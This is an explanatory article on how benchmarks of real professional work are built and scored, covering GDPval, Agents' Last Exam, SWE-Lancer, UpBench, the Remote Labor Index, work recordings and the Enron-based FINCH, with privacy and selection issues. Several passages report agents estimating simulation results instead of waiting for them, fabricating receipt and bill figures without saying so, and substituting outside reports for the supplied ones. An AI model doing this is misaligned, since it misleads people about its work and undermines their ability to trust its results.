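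Later models do better by this formula, but the ratio has an upper limit. Using GPT-5.4's score of 83% as the win rate and leaving the times unchanged gives a ratio of about 2.2. Even a model that never lost would reach only about 3.6, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable. Saving more time than that would require shorter reviews or no review at all.

Some of the formula's assumptions make the model look worse than it is. For example, it assumes that the professional redoes every deliverable that lost its comparison, but many of those were usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human version, and they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only that share, GPT-5's ratio would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12.

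Another simplification makes the model look better. The calculation multiplies the average win rate by the average human time, but models won more often on short tasks than on long ones. Suppose the model always succeeds at a one-hour task and always fails at a nine-hour task. The average win rate is 50% and the average time is five hours, so the formula predicts two and a half hours of redoing per task. The professional would spend nine hours redoing the long task, an average of four and a half hours per task. GPT-5's real saving was therefore probably smaller than these averages suggest.

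The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every bad deliverable. About 3% of the losses in the sample were catastrophic, for example because they were dangerously wrong or would have insulted a customer. If the sample is typical, roughly one in fifty of all GPT-5's deliverables would be catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the harm from such mistakes. In some occupations, one missed error could do enough harm to outweigh the time saved on the other 49 tasks.

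The human time is the least reliable number in the calculation, and it is uncertain enough to change whether GPT-5 was worth using in this way. OpenAI's software recorded how long graders spent on their reviews, but the 404 minutes come from the experts' own reports of how long the original work took. Other professionals in the occupation checked these reports and corrected apparent errors, but they hadn't watched the work. If the true average was 291 minutes, GPT-5 saved no time. A table in the paper gives a different average for the same 220 tasks, 9.5 hours, which would make the ratio about 1.24.

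### Turning finished projects into tests that code can grade

GDPval's grading is slow and expensive because a professional has to read every deliverable. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted similar material with results that a program could check. They grouped the computer-based occupations in O*NET into fields with similar work and added some newer specialties, giving 55 fields, from accounting and law to neuroimaging and animation. More than 250 experts contributed.

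An expert first uploads a past project that took days or weeks. The expert then describes the task, with help from AI tools on the submission site, and supplies the input files, the name of the software, the expected deliverable and a way to evaluate it. Reviewers accept the proposal or ask for revisions, much as they would for an academic paper. Engineers then build a virtual computer with the files and software in place, write the grading program and try the task out. If something is missing, they return the task to the expert. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct and that the grading is neither too strict nor too lenient.

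One of the resulting tasks comes from the manufacture of plastic parts. Before a company makes a mold, engineers simulate how the molten plastic will fill it. The agent receives a prepared project in the simulation program Moldex3D and a file of process settings. It has to run the filling, packing, cooling and warping stages and write the resulting pressures, times and weights into a file. The grader gives no points if the file is missing or malformed. Otherwise, it checks whether each number is within 1% of a hidden reference value. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the right screens and submitted a complete file, but it had estimated some of the values instead of waiting for the simulation to finish. It scored 0.48 out of 1.

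A GDPval grader might well have missed the invented numbers, which would look plausible in a neat report. Code is good at catching this kind of error, but the calculation was the only part of the project it could grade. Engineers run simulations to make decisions, such as whether to move the point where the plastic enters, and the test ends before that decision.

Some tasks have to change even more before they can be graded. According to a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the team replaced designing an original role-playing game with reproducing an existing game in a new engine. A program can then make the same moves in both versions and compare the results. A designer might recognize the new task as demanding work, but it no longer requires original ideas. If a task has a range of valid answers, the experts define the range, and any answer within it earns full marks.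 Sun and colleagues use a language model as a judge for a minority of tasks, mostly ones involving video or images, and ask it only narrow yes-or-no questions.

The paper reports 960 workflows and 1,490 task instances. A workflow is a procedure, such as generating instructions for a cutting machine, and an instance is one case of it, such as a particular metal part. Elsewhere the paper divides the 1,490 instances into 960 outside submissions and 530 tasks that the team commissioned, so it isn't clear whether 960 is the number of workflows or of submissions. When the paper appeared, 323 instances had not yet gone through final quality control. The team released about 150 instances and kept most of the others private so that developers couldn't train on them.

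In June 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. A pass requires full marks, so an agent that gets nine numbers right and one wrong fails. On the 38 hardest tasks, the average pass rate was below 1%, which is less surprising than it sounds because the team had put the tasks that most agents failed into this group. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a launch post from a company that supports the project, gives this average as 2.6%, but in the paper's results 2.6% is the best score, or one task out of 38.

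By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 had passed 38.2% of the original public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* and six of the 38 hardest (15.8%). The price of a given score had fallen even faster than scores had risen. GPT-5.5 passed 26.6% in Codex at an estimated cost of $602 for the whole set, while the newer GPT-6 Luna passed 25.0% for $21.

The team plans to replace some of the public tasks about every six months, and version 1.1 has 122 of them. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra first with 47.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9%. Part of the rise from 38.2% to 47.5% comes from the new selection of tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the old set and 43.4% of the new one, and GPT-6 Astra went from 34.2% to 42.6%. Rotating the tasks makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but also harder to measure progress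 over time.

Sun and colleagues classified the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed in June in the Claude Code harness. In about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. Agents also tended to write short programs instead of using the software a professional would, although about a third of the public tasks were meant mainly for graphical applications. The grader doesn't penalize this. In some biology tasks, agents skipped the three-dimensional brain viewer, read the data files directly and still passed.

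### Which work experts hand over

Both benchmarks mostly depend on what experts choose to submit. A person looking through old projects is likely to pick one that went well, has a clear end product and makes sense to an outsider. The bookkeeping clerk would probably submit a Monday when she caught a duplicate invoice, rather than one when she missed it or a week she spent mostly on the phone. OpenAI also ruled out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people.

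OpenAI tried to limit this bias by having experts match their requests to O*NET tasks and by asking others in the occupation how representative each request was. The public tasks averaged 4.5 out of 5. These ratings are good evidence that the individual tasks are realistic, but not that the set is balanced, because all 30 tasks for accountants could be typical and still come from the same third of the job. It would be better to compare the set with a record of how accountants spend their weeks, but neither the experts' files nor O*NET can provide one.

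The contributors to Agents' Last Exam had a different reason to be selective. The launch post offered co-authorship for accepted tasks and awards from a fund of more than $100,000. It asked for work that takes experts days and said that open-ended work with unlimited valid results was unsuitable. People who want their tasks accepted will send in difficult projects with checkable answers. The 47.5% pass rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of ordinary work in these professions that agents can do, and the true share could be higher or lower.

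The choice of experts also affects the comparison with people. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten, so a model that ties with a GDPval expert may be better than the typical person in that job. To calculate costs, however, OpenAI valued the experts' time at the median wage for their occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates what such experienced people cost.

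A finished deliverable is also usually one piece of a longer project, but GDPval gives the model the correct files at the start of every task. *DeliverBench* (2026) has an agent work through each of 11 projects from beginning to end, using its own earlier deliverables as inputs. The agent's early mistakes carry over into the final package unless it goes back and fixes them, which it can't do in a one-shot test.

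### Files from other people's companies

The most authentic material is the file a worker sent to a manager, but it usually belongs to the employer. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was collecting such files through Handshake AI, a company that supplies training data. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which summarizes WIRED's report, OpenAI asked contractors for real work from past or current jobs, along with the original request. A GDPval task has the same two parts. Storyboard18 adds that OpenAI wanted the files themselves, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories, not summaries.

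The contractors have to remove confidential and personal information before they upload anything, and OpenAI gave them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing". Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 see a serious intellectual property risk in relying on each contractor to recognize what is confidential. A tool can find names and account numbers, but it may miss a trade secret such as a profit margin. The contractor may not recognize it either, especially years after leaving the company.

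The employer, whose secrets could be exposed, may never learn that anyone uploaded the file. Many employment contracts forbid sharing internal documents even with the names removed, so a contractor could break an agreement while following OpenAI's instructions exactly. An AI company that receives thousands of such files could face claims from employers it has never dealt with. If it has already trained a model on a file, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

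Redaction can also spoil the task. Suppose the bookkeeping clerk replaces the suppliers' names by hand before uploading her 60 invoices. If she writes "Supplier A" on one copy of the duplicate bill and "Supplier F" on the other, the two no longer look like duplicates. If she changes the amounts to protect the company's prices, the forty-cent difference may disappear or a new discrepancy may appear. She could avoid these problems by replacing every name and amount consistently, but that takes time, and a competitor might still recognize a large order from its date and contents.

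Benchmark builders have found other ways to limit the exposure. GDPval uses fictitious names for private individuals, and OpenAI removed details that could identify the experts who wrote the public tasks. Agents' Last Exam keeps many tasks that need private data or licensed software out of its public set. This gives the owners of the data and software some protection, but outside researchers can't check those tasks for errors.

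OpenAI reportedly wants the contractors' files for both training and evaluation. A project is no longer a fair test of a model that was trained on it, so the company has to keep the training and evaluation files separate. This may be difficult if a contractor uploads several versions of the same spreadsheet, or if two former colleagues both submit a presentation they made together.

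## Using freelance jobs that clients paid for

On a freelance marketplace such as Upwork, a client describes a job, agrees on a price with a freelancer and pays once the work is acceptable. Each job can therefore give a benchmark builder the brief, the price, the finished product and evidence that the client accepted it. Office files like those used for GDPval seldom come with a price, because employers pay a salary rather than a fee for each file. Scale AI chose freelance work for the Remote Labor Index because it shows most clearly what agents can do on their own.

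Suppose the furniture manufacturer had no bookkeeping clerk and hired a freelancer to check its 60 invoices. Someone at the company would have to write down which records to compare and what the list should contain, since the freelancer has never seen the office. These instructions save the benchmark builder much of the work of writing a specification, but they also make the job more clearly defined than the clerk's before any researcher sees it.

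### A million dollars of software jobs

OpenAI released the first well-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-Lancer, in February 2025. It contains over 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, that paid about $1 million in total. Many come from Expensify, a maker of expense-tracking software that offers rewards for fixing problems in its public code.

In some tasks the model has to change the code. Experienced engineers prepared and checked end-to-end tests, which operate the whole application as a user would, for example by logging in, entering an expense and checking that the right total appears. Such tests can accept any working fix, however it is written. In the other tasks the model acts as the manager and chooses among proposals for solving a problem. It succeeds if it picks the one the real manager picked.

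SWE-Lancer scores a model by the money it would have earned. The model gets a job's full price if it succeeds and nothing otherwise, so fixing twenty $50 bugs counts as much as finishing one $1,000 job. At launch the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000, but no model completed most of the coding jobs. That result is nearly two years old and is a poor guide to current agents. Researchers have since applied the approach to work outside software, while OpenAI has moved away from marketplace jobs. Three of the four SWE-Lancer researchers later worked on GDPval.

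### Simple jobs from Upwork's own records

*Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues at Upwork, uses jobs from the company's own records, so the researchers didn't have to buy them. They kept only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone, meaning that the client paid once, for one delivery. An automated "Qualification Agent" then judged whether each job was feasible. Finally, people checked a smaller "Verified" set by hand to make sure the jobs were valid and contained no personal information. Average payouts ranged from $35 to $250 per job.

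The team's next benchmark, *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has 322 jobs. They left out hourly work because they considered its scope and the quality of its outcome ambiguous. Freelancers with perfect satisfaction scores judged whether each job post contained enough context to do the work, and a second expert checked the jobs that passed. The freelancers also turned each post into a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria, which they labeled critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Clients had often included some specific criteria in their posts. One client, for example, asked for six advantages and three disadvantages, each under 42 characters.

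For privacy reasons, these freelancers could not see the client's messages or the product the client had accepted. The payment shows that the job was real and that someone could do it, but graders can't compare the agent's work with the accepted product. If the client changed the request in a message halfway through, the rubric still reflects the old request. Yi and colleagues describe the jobs as simple, well-defined and low in complexity, so even a perfect score would reveal little about larger projects.

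### How the Remote Labor Index chose its 240 projects

The Remote Labor Index covers much larger jobs. In one, the client wanted five short animations and a 3D model of a new pair of earbuds, and supplied only pictures. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from Upwork's 64 categories of work. They removed those that need physical labor, teamwork or contact with the client, and those whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimization. They also removed content writing and related categories, because AI could already complete many of those projects. They then posted a job in each of the roughly 43 remaining categories, asking freelancers to sell samples of their past work.

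The team hired 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and supplied 550 projects. The team cut these down through review and cleaning. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including about 40 that the team found online or commissioned to cover rarer kinds of work, so not every project had a paying client. The freelancers confirmed that they had the right to sell their work. The team blurred clients' faces, replaced company names and logos with invented ones, and rewrote every brief under the same three headings.

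Leaving out the writing categories makes the test more informative about what AI can't yet do, but it also lowers the score. If a tenth of the projects had been writing jobs, an agent that completed all of those and 2.5% of the rest would have scored about 12%.

### Would a client accept it?

An evaluator reads the brief, opens the freelancer's product and the agent's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The agent's version has to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did, but it may leave out minor things that the freelancer also left out. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

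Three evaluators vote on each deliverable, and the majority decides. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because nearly every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The team's audits are better evidence. The team rechecked every accepted deliverable, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 random comparisons and found no good work that had been wrongly rejected. However, a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

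### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, a commercial agent, had the best score in October 2025, completing six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, and GPT-5 completed four. The successes were mostly audio editing, logos and advertisements, along with report writing and interactive charts.

The evaluators explained in written comments what went wrong with the rest. They judged 45.6% of deliverables to be of poor quality and 35.7% incomplete, while 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files and 14.8% were inconsistent. A deliverable could have several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next.

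Some of these failures may have come from the setup. Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents had only an hour per project and little relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers that the agents used, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes. Even after the team installed more software and extended the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%.

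Scores rose sharply in July 2026. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists Claude Fable 5 first with 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the Center for AI Safety initially announced 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 of the projects. The RLI standings predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

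The newer agents also worked under far more generous conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they could work for up to 24 hours on a desktop with over 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better support, and the published scores don't separate their effects.

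Even so, the human evaluators remained hard to replace. For an apartment redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, made with an image generator, and a malformed 3D model. A client who opened the 3D model would notice the defects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

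### What the price measures

Weighting jobs by price accounts for differences in their size, but it can give a single job a large share of the total. In the Remote Labor Index, price correlates with the hours that freelancers reported (0.785 on logarithmic scales). The mean price is $633, the median is $200, and the most expensive project cost $22,500. An agent that completed only that project would have an automation rate (the share of projects completed) of 0.4% but would earn almost 16% of the available money.

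The launch results show the same effect on a smaller scale.

| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned (of $143,991) |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 |

GPT-5 earned more than Grok 4 despite completing one fewer project. The models completed so few projects that a single job can change their ranking by earnings, so the number of completed projects is a more stable score. Earnings are more useful for estimating how much paid work an agent could take over.

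For that purpose, however, the cost of using the agent matters too. Mazeika and colleagues calculate what they call "autoflation", the fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) / (sum of the human costs)

If three jobs cost $100, $200 and $700 and an agent can do only the first, for $5, the cost of the bundle falls from $1,000 to $905 and autoflation is 9.5%. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the effort of checking which attempts succeeded. Failed attempts were cheap, since an attempt cost $2.34 on average at launch. But evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to check each deliverable, so one person would have needed about 46 hours to go through 240 of them and find Manus's six good ones.

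The newer agents can also be expensive to run. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Its real costs were presumably lower, because the team set the budget so that most projects would finish within it.

The prices are weaker evidence than clients' receipts would be, because freelancers reported them from memory or records, and some gave a fair price for redoing the work instead of what a client had paid. Most are still more closely tied to real transactions than the prices in $OneMillion-Bench, which *JobBench* describes as an expert's hours multiplied by a market wage.

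Old prices also become less informative as the market changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. If clients learn that an agent can make a logo for $5, few will keep paying $200. A benchmark that uses the old price would still credit the agent with $200.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on another

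In autumn 2025, GDPval suggested that AI was approaching professional quality, while the Remote Labor Index suggested that it could do almost none of the work. GPT-5 won or tied 39.0% of its GDPval comparisons but completed 1.7% of the Index's projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Typical files | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, audio, 3D models, building plans |
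| Source | Experts in 44 occupations | Mostly freelancers' past projects |
| Notable exclusions | Work that depends on unwritten knowledge or proprietary software | Most writing, teamwork, contact with clients |
| Pass standard | Expert prefers the model's work or calls a tie, without knowing whose is whose | Majority of evaluators would accept it as a client, with the freelancer's version as reference |

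The difference in length is a weak explanation, because in the July 2026 results, agents' success on the Index did not fall as the time a human needed rose. Agents still could not do some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. There were too few successes at launch to check whether the same was true then.

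The kind of work probably matters more. GPT-5 could check the text of a report it wrote, but an architectural model has to look right from every angle, and an animation at every moment. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check such work and fix their mistakes. The agents' few successes included reports and charts, which resemble GDPval tasks.

The choice of tasks widened the gap. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, whereas the Index leaves out most writing tasks because models were already good at them. The Index paper presents its mix of tasks as closer to the real freelance market, but it estimates that market's mix by classifying the names of Upwork's categories, without counting the jobs in each. It acknowledges that actual jobs lean more toward software. Agents might therefore have done better on a random sample of Upwork jobs than on the Index.

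Both pass standards give the model credit for matching the human, so they are closer than they look. But when graders choose the version they prefer, strengths can make up for weaknesses. An expert comparing two reports may choose the clearer one despite a missing table, but no client would accept an eight-second video because the animation is beautiful. The Index's evaluators also knew which version was the freelancer's and were told to fail a deliverable as soon as they found a critical flaw. Researchers could measure how much these differences matter by having each group of graders assess the other's deliverables.

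### Jobs written for strangers

Clients tend to post work on a marketplace that an outsider can do. LessWrong user naterush looked through some of SWE-Lancer's tasks and found Expensify staff discussing whether a problem was self-contained enough to offer to outside contractors. Problems that needed more knowledge of the company presumably stayed with its employees. A high score on SWE-Lancer is therefore weak evidence that an agent could replace a staff engineer.

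This is a smaller problem if the question is about freelancers, who also start with a brief and a few files. Brand and Burnham consider such clean assignments more realistic for freelance work than for office work. But the Upwork team's filters exclude hourly jobs and jobs with several milestones, and many real freelance jobs are of these kinds.

SWE-Lancer also gave the agent less information than the human workers had. In the three tasks naterush sampled to check this, the comments under the problem included design work for the solution, but the agent never received them. By naterush's estimate, three quarters of the problems came with screenshots or videos, which the agent couldn't see either. It could run its changes in the application but got back only a text log. In naterush's view, a better-equipped agent would have scored much higher.

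Adding every comment could give the agent too much information, since some may contain the accepted solution or come from the freelancer who got the job. The fairest version would include only what that freelancer could read before starting. Other flaws may help the agent. naterush also found the tests less than robust and expected models to pass some of them without properly fixing the problem.

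Even with the comments restored, an agent couldn't ask questions. The Remote Labor Index forbids questions in its instructions and tried to make them unnecessary by checking that each brief was complete. A freelancer who came across the furniture manufacturer's hinge invoice would probably message the purchasing manager. Under the Index's rules, the brief or the input files would have to include the agreed price increase, and the agent would only have to read it.

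## Recording people at work and mining the files they leave behind

The most direct evidence of how people work is what they produce while working: clicks and keystrokes, emails asking for a change, and successive versions of a file. Researchers who use these records don't depend on anyone's memory or on which project an expert chose to submit. But the records don't come with instructions or a correct answer. According to Xu and colleagues, assessing an agent's work draws on the task, the workspace's starting state, the actions taken, the resulting state and the outcome. Each kind of record contains some of these, and researchers have to reconstruct the rest.

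| What a test needs | Screen recording | Emails with attachments | Two versions of a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Inferred from the actions | Often stated in a message | Inferred from the changes |
| Starting state | Only what appeared on screen | The original file, if someone attached it | The earlier version |
| Actions | Every click and keystroke | Mostly missing | Only their combined effect |
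| Result | Whatever the worker had on screen at the end | The finished file, if someone attached it | The later version |

### From a screen recording to a test

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* recorded people at work with a tool that logs each mouse and keyboard action and takes a screenshot with it. The raw logs are almost unreadable. The average recording of a person had 5,831 actions, partly because the tool logged every letter as a separate keystroke. The researchers merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls, and counted two clicks within a tenth of a second as a double click, which reduced the average to 981 actions.

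They then had to cut the recording into segments, one for each activity. Their software compared consecutive screenshots pixel by pixel and cut wherever the picture changed a lot, such as when someone switched from a browser to a code editor. This produced too many cuts, because zooming in on a page also changes most of the picture, so they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to merge neighboring segments that seemed to belong together. Under the published prompt, the model checks only whether the two screens show the same software. That rule would split the clerk's check of a single invoice into several segments as she moved between the ledger and her email, and it would merge two unrelated jobs done in the same spreadsheet.

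Next, the model inferred the goal of each segment and gave it a name. It started with the smallest steps and summarized them into larger ones. In the clerk's case, "open the invoice" and "open the purchase order" might become "compare the invoice with the order", and sixty of those might become "find invoices to hold". Some actions have no clear goal. According to the study, some people click on blank areas of the screen out of hesitation or anxiety, and even they may struggle to explain why.

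A test also needs the task's starting state, but a recording contains only the records the worker opened. An agent attempting the clerk's task might open others, so it helps to save a copy of the whole ledger beforehand, as engineers sometimes do with their own projects. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* avoided this problem by recording people on prepared tasks, most of them from TheAgentCompany, which already had files and software in place.

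Finally, the worker should check the result, since only the clerk knows whether "find invoices to hold" describes what she was doing. The study's researchers relied on a language model and their own judgment instead. The model rated the actions as matching the stated goal in 92.8% of the human steps, and rated 83.8% of the steps as distinct from their neighbors. The researchers' own judgments agreed substantially with the model's. But the model's instructions required it to approve any step that attempted to make progress toward the goal, and even a step with no recorded actions, so a plausible but wrong account of what someone was doing could have passed.

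### An earlier dataset with written guides

An earlier project came closer to checking with the worker, because the people who made the recordings also wrote down what they had done. *WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,928 recordings of 598 short workflows, such as canceling an order. Each includes a video, a log of actions and a step-by-step guide. The researchers wanted to know whether models could help companies document their procedures. They cite an estimate that defining the workflow takes 60% of the time in a typical project to improve a business process.

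The recordings show thirteen annotators working through tasks on copies of four kinds of website, including a shop and a forum, rather than people doing their own jobs. The researchers used this setup because privacy concerns kept them from getting real company data. The average workflow took 37 seconds.

The researchers measured how much each type of evidence helps a model reconstruct what someone did. GPT-4 wrote a guide for each workflow, and they compared its steps with the annotator's using F1, a score that penalizes both invented and missing steps and has a maximum of 1.

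| What GPT-4 received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the goal of the workflow | 0.49 |
| Goal and screenshots | 0.71 |
| Goal, screenshots and log of actions | 0.82 |

GPT-4 could guess much of a procedure without seeing any of it, which makes its mistakes hard to spot. For example, it added a step for navigating to the shop's administration page even though the recording started there.

GPT-4 was good at judging whether a workflow had reached its goal (F1 of 0.90) but poor at judging whether someone had followed a written procedure exactly (F1 of 0.27). These scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. The second task still matters for benchmarks because a researcher who wants to grade an agent's method has to know which steps the agent took.

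Wornow and colleagues suggested persuading a large company to install their recording script. Later academic work has instead produced better tools and longer recordings. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) cites two other projects that record computer use, OpenCUA and one on "general user models".

### Comparing 48 human runs with 64 agent runs

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* compares freelancers with AI agents on 16 tasks, including matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers from Upwork with relevant experience, who could use any software, including AI. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. Because the researchers set the tasks, the recordings show how the freelancers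 worked, but not what they would otherwise have done that day.

The researchers compared pairs of runs by having a language model match the steps of one with those of the other, then correcting the matches by hand. They report that people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. An appendix gives 74.6% for all pairs of people and agents, and 84.4% for pairs in which the agent finished the task and the person worked without AI.

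This similarity largely disappeared when the researchers divided the steps into smaller ones. The agents matched 34.9% of the smaller steps taken by people who wrote programs and only 7.1% of those taken by people who did not. For example, a person and an agent can both "create the slides", but the person moves boxes around in PowerPoint while the agent writes Python.

On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the OpenHands agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. These agents are from 2025, and more recent ones would probably do better.

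The recordings also showed how the agents failed. In one task, an agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble extracting figures from the company reports it had received and searched the web for other reports to use instead. Someone who saw only the finished files might have missed both problems.

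Even a recording doesn't help if the researcher reads only the automatic summary. The study's software tended to repeat the user's instruction when it named an agent's steps. For example, it labeled one step as creating a script to extract data from five receipts, although the log of actions showed that the agent had invented all five entries.

The recordings of people showed habits that the finished work wouldn't. Proficient workers often checked their intermediate results, and people reread the instructions during long tasks. About a quarter of the 48 human runs, or roughly a dozen, involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while people who had it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and fix its output. The slowdown is weak evidence because only a quarter of the people who used AI had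 it do the whole task, so the figure probably comes from about three runs. The researchers also suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to give AI the whole task.

Knowing the individual steps also helps people decide which ones to delegate. Manus failed one data analysis task because it couldn't find the files. When a person collected the files first, Manus finished the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person working alone. A pass-or-fail score for the original attempt would not have shown that Manus could do most of the work.

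### Tasks hidden in Enron's emails and spreadsheets

Researchers can also use the files office workers have already produced, without recording anyone. *FINCH* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work, draws mainly on about 500,000 emails and 15,000 spreadsheets from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. A US regulator made the emails public during an investigation. *FINCH* also uses other collections of spreadsheets, as well as reports from companies, governments and international organizations.

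GPT-5 searched the emails for messages that stated a business goal, such as updating a ranking, and referred to an attached spreadsheet. In the best cases, the thread included both the original file and the corrected one, so it contained the task, the starting state and the answer. Such threads were rare. More often one of the files was missing, and the builders had to find or make it.

Other tasks came from comparing two versions of a spreadsheet, which can reveal work that nobody described in writing. Suppose the clerk keeps her invoices in a spreadsheet and saves a copy every day. A comparison of two copies might show these changes:

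| Change from Monday to Tuesday | What a researcher might infer |
|---|---|
| 58 blank status cells now contain "pay" and two contain "hold" | She checked 60 invoices |
| The agreed price of hinges rises from $1.10 to $1.25 | She updated the price list |
| One column is wider | Probably nothing |

For *FINCH*, GPT-5 listed the changes between two versions of a file and proposed a task that would explain them. Experts then decided whether the changes formed a meaningful piece of work. If they accepted the task, they wrote precise instructions and edited both files until the only differences were the ones the instructions called for.

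Turning the changes into instructions can reveal the hardest part of the work. "Mark each invoice as pay or hold" is a fair test, because the model still has to find the two bad invoices. "Change the price of hinges to $1.25" only requires typing, because it supplies the new price, which the clerk had to know.

The later version of a file also shows only what the worker did, which may have been a mistake. The experts checked that the files matched the instructions, but they couldn't ask Enron's staff what they had meant to do. All five experts had a background in computer science, and two also had one in finance. The work took more than 700 hours, or about four hours for each of the 172 workflows, so building a test from existing files still takes a lot of work.

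Files preserve some knowledge that workers might never mention in an interview. In one Enron pricing sheet, a column heading suggests a daily measure of exposure to a gas price, but the formula shows that the column deals with a 55-day payment schedule. Models often relied on headings and displayed values and gave too little attention to formulas. In a review of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, faulty reasoning about formulas was the most common cause, at 35%.

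In December 2025, human graders passed GPT-5.1 Pro on 38.4% of the workflows and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 25.0%. GPT-5.1 Pro passed 48.6% of the single-task workflows but only one of the 18 with four or more tasks. Both models are now about a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents' abilities. Newer models may also score higher without being better at accounting, because Enron's emails have been public for more than twenty years and developers have probably included many of them in training data. The experts' instructions, however, are new.

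### Reasons, conversations and rejected options

Besides the conversation about the hinges, a recording of the clerk's Monday leaves out what happens during pauses. If she stops typing for four minutes, she may be thinking about a supplier, asking a colleague or making coffee. A model that labels the recording will probably skip the gap, because it contains no actions to label.

Options she considered and rejected are even harder to recover. She may have thought about holding the invoice that was off by forty cents, remembered that the supplier was reliable, and moved on. The recording would look the same if she had not noticed the difference. An agent that learned from it might conclude that clerks ignore all small discrepancies, or only those from this supplier, and the two rules would lead to different decisions on later invoices.

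WONDERBREAD offers some evidence that good judgment is hard to infer from a list of steps. Its annotators ranked the quality of procedures that several people had written for the same workflow, and the models' rankings had almost no correlation with the annotators' rankings. The models were from 2024, and part of the problem may lie in the human rankings, since people judge quality differently.

Researchers could recover some of the reasons by playing the recording back to the clerk and asking about each pause. She would have to rely on memory again, but recalling a particular moment while seeing it on the screen is easier than describing her job in general. The review would also take up much of a workday.

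Some work barely involves a computer, so recording more screens would do little to capture it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* left out communication and decision-making to focus on work that an agent could do alone. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with US employment and found that they largely omitted interpersonal skills, which most jobs require.

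### Consent and other people's data

All three projects avoided recording employees in their own workplaces. One hired freelancers for invented tasks, another had annotators use copies of websites, and the third used files from a company that no longer exists. Companies that record their own staff can get more realistic material, but they face much harder questions about consent.

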